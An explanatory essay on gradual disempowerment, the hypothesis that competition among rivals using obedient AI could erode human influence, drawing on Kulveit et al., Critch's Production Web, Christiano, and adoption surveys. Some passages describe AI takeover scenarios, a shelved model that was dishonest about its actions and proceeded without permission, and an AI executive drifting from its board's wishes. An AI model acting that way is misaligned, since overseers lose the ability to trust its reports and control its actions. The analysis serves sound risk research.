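# Gradual Disempowerment in a World of Many Powers Whose AIs Serve Their Human Principals

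## The claim and the terms it needs

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their collective influence over the economy, culture and the state, possibly for good, as AI systems gradually take over what people contribute to them. People have this influence largely because those institutions need their labour, judgement and cooperation. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, and a shorter version of the paper, *Position* (2025), was presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The process doesn't require any AI to rebel. In the most demanding version of the claim, many rival powers each run AI systems that do exactly what the people in charge of them want, and the public still ends up able to change very little.

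In a hypothetical trading country, AI systems do almost every job better and more cheaply than people. A firm that makes hammers has replaced its whole staff with machines. The owner was fond of her workers and didn't want to replace them, but a competitor had already automated and most customers just wanted the cheapest hammer. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* explains gradual disempowerment with a similar firm, and AI can take over work in a ministry or a home in the same way. The country still has a finance minister, but her AI systems draft the budget, forecast its effects honestly and carry out whatever she signs. Most of the government's revenue comes from automated firms. Each family also has an AI assistant that shops, summarizes the news and writes to the council exactly as the family tells it to.

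Now suppose that most citizens want all this to slow down, and they elect a party that promises to do it. The new minister asks her AI systems what would happen, and they truthfully report that the firms would move abroad and take the tax revenue with them, so she drops the plan. Citizens have little power to strike because hardly any of them have jobs, and a boycott makes little difference because households now buy only a small part of what firms sell. The majority fails to get the slowdown it voted for, even though every AI in the country has followed its instructions.

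David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, described the political half of this picture to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in August 2025. He expected competition to leave any governing party so little room that it would have to disempower the population, whatever it had promised. He was not predicting that some new party would seize power and keep it. In Wiblin's summary, the claim holds "even if every AI does exactly what it's told".

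People may not feel that they are losing anything. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, the RAND policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes three ways in which people could stop making decisions: organisations automate them out of a decision, AI systems join the group that decides, or AI systems choose which options people see. He argues that each act of delegation may be sensible on its own, but millions of them can add up to a situation in which no human is really deciding anything.

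### Principals and powers

A principal is the person or institution on whose behalf an AI system acts, such as the owner of the hammer firm, the ministry, or the family. An AI is aligned if it does what its principal wants, whether or not it serves anyone else.

An AI assistant can serve one person well and, in doing so, leave another with less power. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested this in small simulated worlds where an assistant helped one user while a bystander was present, and measured how often the bystander lost power over what happened there. When the assistant could intervene directly, it disempowered the bystander in 96% of the generated settings if it inferred and pursued its user's goal, and in 27% if it tried to maximise its user's own power to act. More capable assistants did not always disempower the bystander more. A grid with three parties is much simpler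 than an economy, so the result establishes little beyond the possibility of such harm, but that possibility is what matters here.

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly, to mean the degree to which any system, whether an AI, an economy or a state, satisfies what people want. Societal alignment is a better name for this wider property. They claim only that some mechanisms keep present-day economies and states roughly in line with human wants, not that these systems are just or please everyone. In the trading country, societal alignment is falling even though every AI is aligned.

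Polarity is the number of independent top-level powers in the world. A multipolar world has several, none of which can bind the rest. A world with only one is a singleton, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced. His *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territorial allocation.

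Bostrom's definition of a "singleton" is much broader than the "world dictator" people often take it to mean. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another and could spot and punish those who broke it. A singleton may also contain a great variety of independent groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does. Polarity is therefore the number of powers at the top, regardless of how many people have a say in what those powers do, so a world of twenty democracies and a world of twenty tyrannies are both multipolar.

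On Bostrom's account, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, including arms races and evolutionary pressures that lead to outcomes nobody wants. The minister in the trading country lacked this ability. She could have slowed automation if the country next door had been bound to do the same.

### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues set out their case as six claims:

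1. People take part in large societal systems, such as governments and markets, and these systems mostly produce outcomes that people want. Nothing about the systems guarantees that.

2. Two things keep them in line. People steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on human labour and thought in order to work at all.

3. If the systems come to depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and what the systems produce might drift further from what people want.

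4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively than people do, which widens the gap.

5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse. A company can turn money into favourable regulation, and favourable regulation into more money.

6. If the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people would probably lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. In the extreme they could not secure their own survival, which makes this an existential catastrophe.

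The claim depends mostly on a distinction between two things that keep the systems in line, explicit control and implicit alignment. Explicit control is deliberate steering, such as voting, striking, boycotting, refusing to work in an industry or giving money to a cause. Implicit alignment is the pull towards human interests that exists because a system cannot run without people. Someone in a rich city can reliably buy a coffee although no farmer, shipper or barista had that customer in mind, because customers have money, and they have money mainly because their work is worth something to others. A government has to keep its police and soldiers reasonably content, since they can refuse an order or stand aside while somebody else overthrows it. An ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them.

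Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment matters more than explicit control, and that its importance is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. This is plausible, but the lack of a clean comparison also makes their claim hard to test. The nearest cases are societies where implicit alignment is partly missing, such as states that live off oil revenue.

The two mechanisms are also less separate than they look in the list. A strike is an explicit act, but it works only if the employer needs the strikers. Much the same is true of protest, and to some extent of voting, which has more force when a government cannot function without its citizens' cooperation. As Duvenaud puts it, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." In the trading country, people kept all their formal rights but were no longer needed in the way that had given those rights force.

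The six claims differ in strength. The claims about how societies work now are assertions of fact that historians and economists can dispute. The one about falling dependence begins with "if" and ends with "might". The conclusion is worded more strongly, but Kulveit and colleagues call disempowerment "likely" only if systems have already drifted a long way. So a reader could accept all six claims and still expect things to go well, by doubting that economies, cultures and states will come to need people so much less, or that people would let it happen. Kulveit and colleagues answer those doubts with arguments about competition and about how pressure on one system spreads to others.

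### Relative and absolute disempowerment

How bad the outcome would be depends on whether people end up in relative or absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than anyone today, but control a shrinking share of what happens. The economy grows fast, and people live on investments, redistribution or a basic income while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. Crime falls and public services improve. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what the current law is. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. Automated industry outbids them for land, energy and raw materials, or they live under rules that no human can follow, in a state that no longer needs their consent.

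The relative kind may not be a harm at all. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the paper, raises the objection that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a very good outcome. It argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that better decision-makers that share their aims could increase their effective control over events. Kulveit and colleagues concede that a culture made mostly by machines for people is not obviously bad in itself. Whether the relative kind is a harm seems to depend on whether people in general could take the decisions back. A client who can dismiss her lawyer has lost no control by hiring one, but the citizens of the trading country could dismiss every assistant they own and be no closer to slowing automation.

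The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is a weaker part of the case, and Duvenaud told Wiblin it was one of the fuzzier parts of the story. He said people might enjoy cheap goods and luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy keeps doubling. The danger comes later, when some basic resource such as land or power runs short and people have to compete with machines for it. He had no conclusive story for why people would not go on collecting a small rent forever. He still puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80%.

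### Takeover, coups and job loss

In the familiar story of AI takeover, systems with goals of their own outmanoeuvre people, often after a period of deception, and seize control quickly. Gradual disempowerment requires neither hidden goals nor a seizure of control. Speed is the more visible difference, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of several such hypotheses, groups Kulveit and colleagues with other "gradual scenarios" on that basis. But cause matters more than speed, because a slow catastrophe can still involve AIs that disobey. In the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's gradual scenario, AI-induced weaknesses pile up in society until some event triggers a collapse, and disobedient AI could supply many of those weaknesses.

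In a coup, a small group sets out to take power, using AI in place of the soldiers and officials who might have refused to help. Gradual disempowerment has no such plotters. Coups are one form of power concentration, in which influence moves from most people to a few. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish power concentration from their own worry, that AI systems could gain power at the expense of humans as a whole. This distinction is harder to maintain if every AI obeys a principal, because an obedient system has no aims of its own to impose. Influence that the public loses must then go to a few principals or to nobody. The hammer-maker illustrates the second possibility, since she sacked people against her own wishes and gained no freedom by doing so. People disagree about how common such cases would be. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* includes a guess that scenarios of this kind are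 about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Job loss may cause disempowerment, but it is a poor definition of it. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved to other work that employers still needed them to do, so they kept their leverage. A retired voter has no job but is not disempowered, as long as the state still depends on people like her children. People might also be disempowered while keeping their jobs and salaries, if all they do is approve what AI systems propose.

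*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, uses the word more narrowly. It concerns "situational" disempowerment, in which reliance on an assistant distorts a person's picture of reality or leads them to value judgements that are not authentically their own. This can contribute to gradual disempowerment if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, even though the teams' output no longer reflects human values. But a society could also lose its collective influence without chatbots misleading any of its members.

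### The hardest case

Kulveit and colleagues argue mainly about incremental progress, in which AI improves without sudden jumps, and not specifically about many powers with fully aligned AI. Some of their mechanisms involve AI that does not simply obey people, such as systems that effectively own themselves. They say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient", and that societal systems can drift while each AI "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". Following a specification is slightly weaker than doing what a principal wants, so in the second passage they stop short of claiming that this drift can happen even when every AI does what its principal wants.

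A multipolar world of aligned AIs is the hardest case for their argument because it removes the usual causes of disaster. No AI deceives its principal, and no single ruler can impose a bad plan on the whole planet. Obedience is a premise here and not an achievement: in September 2026 OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, was not always honest with users about what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. (It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported.)

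Without those causes, any remaining harm must come from the falling need for people and from how the choices of separate principals combine. Rivalry among many powers keeps any one of them from ruling the rest, but it also gives each a reason to automate before its neighbours do.

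## How competition moves decisions from people to machines

Rivals can push one another into giving up control that none of them wanted to give up. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), is one influential account of how this might happen with AI. It tells several versions of a story about companies in which humanity dies out, although no single person or machine is to blame. The main versions begin with "someday", and they illustrate a type of process rather than forecast events.

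### The Production Web

In the first version, which Critch labels 1a, technology companies start selling management assistants. This software reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can direct their staff for them and even settle quarrels. It spreads through nearly every industry and up the hierarchy, sometimes as far as the chief executive. Firms without it begin to fall behind, so they adopt it too.

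The automated firms turn out to work best with one another. A firm that doesn't wait for human managers answers sooner, handles more deals at once and negotiates more inventively, so automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more among themselves. Manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything join them. Eventually this group, the "production web", can run without any input from companies outside it. One member develops an engineering assistant that can improve the management software, and within a few years most of the companies have no human workers left. (The workers get very generous retirement packages.)

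Hardly anyone has grounds for complaint at this stage, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. The institutions that might step in are slower than the firms. Human-run banks process payments too slowly, so the firms switch to digital currencies and auditors lose the paper trail. Courts can't do much because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing very well. Even board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everybody agrees that something has gone wrong, the firms' facilities are well defended and people depend on the firms for basic needs. The firms no longer have to please anyone, and they slowly use up or ruin things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

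That last step is the largest leap in the story. Critch describes the companies' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters that were tuned for productive business practice early in the boom. Such a company is not quite an AI doing what its principal wants, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has objected that firms whose AI systems really served their shareholders would not end up like this. Applying the ending to a world of obedient AIs therefore requires further argument. The earlier steps, in which firms hand over their decisions, require only that owners want to stay in business.

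Critch then retells the story with different people and firms doing different things.

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that goes first | Management | Software engineering | Management |
| What one firm adds later | An engineering assistant | A management assistant | An engineering assistant |
| Payments | Firms abandon human-run banks for digital currencies | As in 1a | Some banks automate themselves and keep the business |
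| Regulators | They lose track of what the firms are doing | As in 1a | They demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms |
| Ending | People lose control, then die out | The same | The same |

Version 1c is the most useful of the three because the institutions do roughly what one would hope. Regulators ask the firms and their banks to explain how their spending will benefit society. But the countries with looser rules boom, and stricter ones relax theirs or fall far behind. When citizens ask officials to shut the production web down, governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them. (In a fast variant, 1d, organisations that run as software do all this in little more than a year, but they also plant slanted news and send armed drones to visit heads of state, which takes the story a long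 way from obedient AI.)

### Why correcting one firm may not be enough

The versions share what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to continue no matter which agent performs each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker gets distracted and wanders off, the others carry on and she hurries to rejoin them. It is agent-agnostic because the group still arrives even if the people at the front, who tend to choose the route, change several times.

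If a process is robust, Critch argues, some control loop is probably keeping it going. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when a room gets cold, regardless of the cause. In the Production Web, the loop is competitive pressure to produce. A firm or country that goes back to slower human methods loses business to faster rivals, so the economy as a whole continues to automate. The outcome is the same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether automated banks replace human ones or the human ones automate. Critch warns against treating the process as an agent with its own wishes.

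Suppose ten firms of equal size make hammers, and nine have handed their decisions to AI. The tenth keeps its managers because its owner cares about having people in charge. Automated firms now make 90% of all hammers. If the tenth firm's hammers cost a little more and its customers leave, automated firms will soon make all of them, and the owner's restraint will only have shifted money to competitors. The result is much the same if a regulator cracks down on one reckless firm or an engineer repairs one faulty AI, because the other nine can take over that firm's business.

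Persuading the whole group might work better. Critch points out that, in the restaurant example, it can be easier to talk everyone out of the restaurant than to talk one person out of it, since that person would have to break with the others. Similarly, the tenth hammer-maker might happily accept a rule that binds all ten firms, although she could not afford to follow it alone. Critch thinks it is valuable, and arguably necessary, both to give each AI and company a strong preference against pushing people aside and to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. He adds that nobody has yet worked out what that level would be in any given industry.

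The three stories end the same way, but this is weak evidence that the ending is hard to avoid, because one author wrote all three. They make it plausible that the order of events matters little if competition is strong enough. But the loop only works if requiring human approval puts a company at a disadvantage that customers notice, and if rivals can take those customers. A hammer-maker meets both conditions, while a water company with a local monopoly meets neither. Critch cites historical research on safety standards that found races to the top as well as to the bottom, and he expects the effects of competition to vary by industry.

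### Two earlier versions

Critch credits several forerunners, including Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander coined the term "ascended economy" for a network of companies that runs without people and gradually stops serving human values. His post *Ascended Economy?* (2016) begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in technology, its workers are supporting their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. Alexander then replaces them one at a time. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots build them, software runs the company and an automated fund owns it. Finally, the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. Each replacement makes financial sense, but by the end the company no longer serves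 any purpose outside the economy.

At the extreme, Alexander imagines one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to get steel. They could trade with each other forever without anyone wanting either product. But he sees reasons to doubt this would happen. The first companies have to sell to people, later ones have to sell to those companies, and if you trace ownership back far enough you should always find a human shareholder. So a loop without people would have to form by accident, perhaps because a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any consumer and each layer makes slight errors in serving the next. Small accidents of this sort do happen, and he cites two pricing algorithms that raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million. Alexander doesn't expect the future to look like this, since he thinks superintelligence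 would arrive before anyone could build such an economy.

He asks whether economic activity still leads to something that a person wants, and competition is mostly in the background of his account. Critch makes competition central, so the web of automated firms no longer needs an accident to start, because firms end up in it by trading with whoever responds fastest.

Christiano gives a different cause in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is very good at reaching measurable, short-term goals and much less help with goals people can't measure. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than her real control over resources. Companies and governments therefore have to pursue proxies. Profit is a good enough proxy for value to customers for a time, but pursuing it powerfully enough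 will eventually lead to manipulation, captured regulators and fraud. People fix the proxies as they fail, until the system becomes too complicated for humans to reason about.

Competition also makes it hard to slow down in Christiano's story, where states that put the brakes on "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". But the problem starts with the machines' goals, and he presents the story as what could happen if people fail to build AI that tries to do what its users intend. Much of it would therefore not happen if every AI obeyed its principal. The competitive pressure Critch describes would remain, because an owner who is afraid of losing customers can tell a perfectly obedient AI to stop asking for her approval.

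### Four pressures

Kulveit and colleagues make the same point more generally and list four incentives that would push an economy towards AI, the first of which is competition. They expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, so companies that insist on strict human oversight would be at a significant disadvantage and might not survive.

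AI is also easier to scale. A firm that needs a hundred more tax accountants has to find people with years of training. A firm with a competent AI accountant can copy it for the price of the computing power, and one update improves every copy. Investors have good reason to prefer companies that can grow like this. Gaps in regulation add to the advantage. Anyone who employs people has to deal with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems carried few equivalent costs when Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025.

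*Gradual Disempowerment* calls the last pressure anticipatory disinvestment, in which people and firms stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over. For example, a student might decide against accountancy, and an accountancy firm might close its trainee scheme. A few years later there would be fewer good human accountants, so AI would more easily outperform those available, and the next student would have less reason to train.

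Only the first of these depends on rivals. A monopolist would also like staff it can copy, and would avoid payroll taxes if it could. So an agreement among competitors to slow down would leave much of the pressure in place. The regulatory gap looks easiest to close, since a government could tax AI work as it taxes wages. But the minister in the trading country had to drop a similar plan when she learned that firms would move abroad.

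Anticipatory disinvestment can begin before the automation works, and even if it never does. Expectations of job cuts have run ahead of events. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations, conducted in May and June. In the previous year's survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to shrink their workforce within a year. In 2026 only 14% reported that it had, yet 39% expected cuts over the following year. A company that planned its training around the earlier forecasts would have trained too few people. Employees seem less worried than executives. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), executives predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Neither result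 is about training, so the evidence for anticipatory disinvestment is still thin.

### Are firms that delegate less losing ground?

Competition moves decisions from people to machines only if those who are slow to adopt AI lose out to their rivals. By late 2026, large firms were clearly adopting AI faster than small ones, but there was very little sign that holding back was hurting firms.

Tinkoff and colleagues found that, among respondents whose organisations had annual revenue of at least $1 billion, the share scaling up AI agents (systems that can plan and carry out several steps by themselves) rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Among smaller organisations, it stayed at 22%. Across all respondents, 37% credited AI with any contribution to operating profit, about the same as the year before, though profits should have started to move if handing work to agents paid off quickly. The "high performers",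 who attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant, were still about 6% of the sample.

Those high performers resemble Critch's automated firms in that they are more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most parts of the business. But they are also more likely to have worked out when a human needs to check what the AI produces. This counts somewhat against the view that strict oversight is a handicap, but doesn't contradict it, since a firm that decides where checks are needed also decides where to skip them. The survey included 92 high performers, which rated their own performance. They may also do well with AI simply because they are well run.

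Respondents most often reported scaling agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, and 32% said their organisation had decided not to buy some piece of software because coding agents let it build its own. This looks more like version 1b, where engineering goes first, than version 1a.

Official figures for all American firms are lower, because most firms are small. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put AI use at 17% to 20% of businesses from December 2025 to May 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was 37%. Use grew among firms with 20 or more employees and didn't change significantly among smaller ones.

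Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because in November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking about AI use "in producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function. In October 2025, under the old wording, 10% of firms reported using AI, and in late April 2026, under the new wording, 19.8% did. At least part of that increase must come from the change in wording. But adoption was already accelerating before the change, with the old measure rising by 2.3 percentage points in the year to October 2024 and by 4 points in the following year. Firms have also predicted their own adoption fairly well. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms said at the start of 2025 that they planned to use AI within six months, and adoption at the end of June was in line with that.

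A company that uses a chatbot to draft its adverts counts as an AI user, so none of these figures measures how many decisions people have given up. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which draws on a special supplement to the Census survey, comes a little closer to measuring this. The 18% of firms that used AI accounted for 32% of employment, but 57% of them used it in three or fewer business functions, which suggests that hardly any are near the production web.

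Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. That is far more than the Census figure, although the two surveys cover different firms and ask different questions. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. A firm can't easily use AI to drive a rival out of business if AI has not made its own workers more productive. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is a modest advantage even if they are right.

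The closest thing to a direct test is *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, by Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026). They had a language model read what 510 large American companies told regulators about AI in their annual reports, and score each company for each year from 1 (no sign of using AI) to 5 (AI at the core of the business). In 2025, 11% scored 5 and another 10% scored 4. Profit margins followed a J-curve, falling as firms began to adopt AI and rising once it was deeply embedded. Among technology companies between 2016 and 2025, the average net margin was 14.4% at score 1, 12.4% at score 3 and 17.4% at score 5. Revenue per employee showed no clear link with adoption.

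The deep adopters' three-point lead over the non-adopters is what we would expect from Critch's story, but it is a correlation, and Yu and colleagues make no causal claim. The top group includes Microsoft and Nvidia, which earn money by selling AI or the chips for it, so their margins are little evidence of what happens to a firm that hands its own decisions to software. Yu and colleagues also do not measure market share, which matters most for the argument. They mention theoretical work by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman in which gradual adoption is the best response to a risky technology, because waiting gives firms time to learn what can go wrong. If that is right, firms can benefit from adopting AI slowly.

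Earlier research gives somewhat more support to the idea that competition rewards firms for adopting AI. Babina and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments* (2025), found that firms investing in AI had faster growth in sales, employment and market value, mainly because they developed new products. Some of those sales presumably came from rivals. But these firms took on staff as they adopted AI, unlike the firms in the Production Web.

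So firms that delegate less are not visibly losing ground, at least not yet. These surveys could easily have missed a small effect, since none of them tracks both market share and how much authority a firm gives AI. The J-curve is also a reason for caution, because adopters do worse at first and gain later. If many firms are still in the dip, the pressure on the rest could rise quite suddenly when they come out of it.

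Competition may also push firms to hand decisions to AI even when AI gives them no real advantage. In the McKinsey survey, 60% of respondents expected their organisation to increase its AI investment over the next year, even though the share seeing any profit from it had not changed. The published results don't show how much of this is due to hope of gain and how much to fear of being left behind. If fear is a large part of the reason, firms may keep handing decisions to AI for some time without any evidence that doing so is profitable.

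## Can every AI serve its principal and the whole still go wrong?

Competition may explain why an owner stops making her AI wait for approval, but not how she ends up with a company that no longer serves her. In 2021, several AI safety researchers disagreed in the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* about whether Critch's story could happen at all if each AI did what its owner wanted.

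### Why doesn't the chief executive warn the board?

Christiano accepted much of the Production Web scenario. He agreed that an aligned firm would also automate fully, trade with other automated firms and produce at close to maximum efficiency, because that is how it would make money for its shareholders. But he could not see at what point such a firm would use its resources against their interests. People already trade under competitive pressure, he noted, and most of what they make still ends up as something somebody wants. He saw no reason for this to change when aligned AIs do the trading.

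He was just as puzzled by the ending, in which food, water and oxygen run short while the factories still get their electricity. If each AI works for people who need oxygen, some of those AIs should be working to supply it. Long before that, an aligned AI chief executive should have told the board where things were heading.

Critch replied that by then the board has told its AI chief executive not to stop for such talks. At first the directors hold regular check-ins with the AI and correct its course. The board realises that these slow meetings are making the company uncompetitive, so it tells the AI to act without them more and more often. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the directors' wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead because "done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but no board reaches a deal. Critch points to antitrust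 law, which limits what competitors may agree to.

On this account the fault is a bargaining failure, in which the parties end up with an outcome they all like less than one they could have agreed on. Christiano agreed that an aligned AI is not automatically good at bargaining, but he thought Critch's chief executive was plainly misaligned. An AI that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants is a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent, and so is an AI that takes your property and won't return it when you ask.

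Some of this disagreement is about the word "alignment", which Critch treats as a matter of degree and thought Christiano was treating as a yes-or-no property. Another commenter suggested that the real disagreement might be about how much work a check-in takes. A company that skips a few is only slightly off course if a small team can do one in a couple of days, but skipping one is much more serious if it takes a large share of the effort that went into training the system.

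If an aligned AI is one that does what its principal wants, Critch seems right about the early steps of the Production Web story and Christiano about its ending. The directors got the speed they wanted, given what their rivals were doing. But an AI that knows its directors are about to suffocate and carries on regardless is not doing what they want. Critch more or less accepted this. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, judged that the story would not be very plausible if either the misalignment or the failure to coordinate were much less severe, and Critch agreed. So the story is a poor guide to how a world of fully obedient AIs would end.

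Such a world could still go wrong in less dramatic ways, and there are four routes worth keeping apart:

1. Bargaining failure. Every principal would prefer a different outcome, but they cannot agree on it or enforce it.

2. Principals who are not the public. The AIs serve firms and ministries, and the harm falls on people who have no say in what those institutions do.

3. Compounding error. Each AI does almost exactly what its principal wants, and the small differences multiply.

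4. Reshaped wishes. The AIs do what their principals want, but living with AI has changed what the principals want.

### Two firms with honest advisers

A small game shows how bargaining can fail without any fault in the AIs. Two firms, Ashby and Birch, make hammers. Each can keep people reviewing its AI's decisions, or delegate and let the AI act alone. The table gives invented annual profits in millions of dollars, with Ashby's first.

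| | Birch keeps review | Birch delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby keeps review | 10, 10 | 3, 14 |
| Ashby delegates | 14, 3 | 8, 8 |

Ashby's owner asks her AI adviser whether to delegate. If Birch keeps its reviewers, Ashby earns 14 by delegating and 10 by not delegating. If Birch delegates, Ashby earns 8 by delegating and 3 by not delegating. Delegating is better either way, so the adviser recommends it. Birch's adviser reasons the same way, and both firms earn 8 when each would have earned 10 if both had kept their reviewers. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither adviser lied or made a mistake, and a more loyal one would have given the same advice.

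An honest adviser would add that both firms could gain from a binding agreement to keep their reviewers. Such an agreement needs inspectors, because a firm that cheats while the other keeps its word earns 14. If inspection costs each firm 1, each is left with 9, which is more than the 8 it earns without an agreement, so both should sign. If it costs 3, each is left with 7, and both advisers should recommend against signing. With the same owners and the same AIs, the outcome therefore depends on whether inspection costs each firm more or less than 2.

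The agreement also needs a penalty. Cheating brings in an extra 4, so if the inspectors catch half of all cheats, the fine has to be more than 8 for cheating to lose on average.

Firms that compete year after year may not need fines, as long as each can see what the other did. Suppose two firms keep their reviewers until one delegates, after which both delegate for good. A firm that cheats gains 4 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so cheating is unprofitable if the firm values next year's profit at least two thirds as much as this year's. Most firms would easily meet that condition in ordinary times. A firm that expects to go bankrupt soon would not, and a firm that expects a year's head start in AI to settle who wins might not either. Agreements are also harder to sustain with more firms, because an eleventh hammer-maker that never signed can take customers from the ten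 that did.

The game is only a partial answer to Christiano, since each firm loses just a fifth of its profit, which is far from losing control of the company. The loss could repeat. If every round of delegation took away another fifth of what remained, ten rounds would leave each firm with about 1.1 of its original 10. But an adviser who foresaw all ten rounds would have a much better case for an agreement, because it would then be worth spending almost 9 on inspection instead of 2. A large loss that somebody forecasts is therefore easier to prevent by agreement than a small one. The dangerous case is a series of losses that nobody adds up, each too small to justify the cost of a contract.

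### Could the AIs arrange the deal themselves?

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, accepted that AIs serving different users might interact in ways that leave all of them worse off, but she disputed that people need to solve this separately. She argued that if AIs already obey their owners, the owners can ask them to work out how to cooperate, and that an AI that is bad at cooperating has a reason to change itself even if there is only a small chance that other AIs will do the same. She thought it plausible that aligning each AI with its own user would solve most of the cooperation problem, though she said this needed more research. Another commenter asked why several AI chief executives wouldn't each warn their boards and then try to broker an agreement.

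In the hammer game, it takes no great intelligence to see that an agreement would help. The useful thing an AI could do is bring the cost of checking down from 3 to less than 2. It might be very good at this. An AI inspector could read all of Birch's records and tell Ashby only whether people had reviewed the decisions, without revealing any trade secrets. The firms' AIs might even be able to inspect each other. The research interests that Critch lists include open-source game theory, which studies players who can read one another's source code. If Ashby's AI can see that Birch's AI will keep its reviewers exactly as long as Ashby does, neither firm has anything to gain by cheating. (They would still need some way of knowing that the code on display is the code that is running.)

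The research group Forethought similarly argues that near-term AI could make it much easier for groups to find deals that benefit everyone and to hold each other to account. One reader replied that the bigger change would come once people trusted a neutral AI intermediary, because they could then attempt deals that nobody tries now. The same reader thought people were underestimating the risks.

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Stefan Torges argues that a world with several very powerful AI systems faces a distinct existential risk of catastrophic bargaining failure, and that aligning each system does not adequately address it. He argues against leaving the problem to the AIs because he thinks developers are better placed to coordinate in advance than the more far-sighted systems that succeed them. One option is to build separate systems that are compatible with one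 another and avoid costly conflicts.

There are at least two reasons to think he may be right. One is that AIs might make dangerous commitments before they start negotiating. Critch's post describes a "flash war", in which two countries each set up a system that will annihilate the other in response to an attack. One system malfunctions and everyone dies, although both countries had the deterrent they asked for. In a commenter's version, the AIs are better behaved, but leaders wrongly assume that systems that excel at other things must also excel at military strategy. The systems recommend hair-trigger threats in good faith, and the war moves too fast for anyone to stop it.

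The researcher Carl Shulman found this unlikely. He expected that an AI capable enough for leaders to hand it their nuclear weapons would be reasonably good at forecasting the risk and would warn them. The commenter was less sure that leaders would notice their AI's weak spots, especially if competition made them eager to deploy it.

The other reason is that obedience helps much less with keeping agreements than with reaching them. Suppose Ashby has signed, and its owner then tells her AI to delegate in secret and deceive the inspectors. A fully obedient AI will comply, so its promise is only about as reliable as its owner's. To make a more reliable promise, the owner has to give up some control in advance by accepting an AI that will refuse her if she later tries to break the contract. Kosoy's AIs that turn themselves into cooperators would need permission to do something like this. An owner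 might well agree, as people do when they sign contracts that a court can enforce. But the resulting AI is slightly less obedient, so this solution departs a little from the assumption that every AI obeys its principal perfectly.

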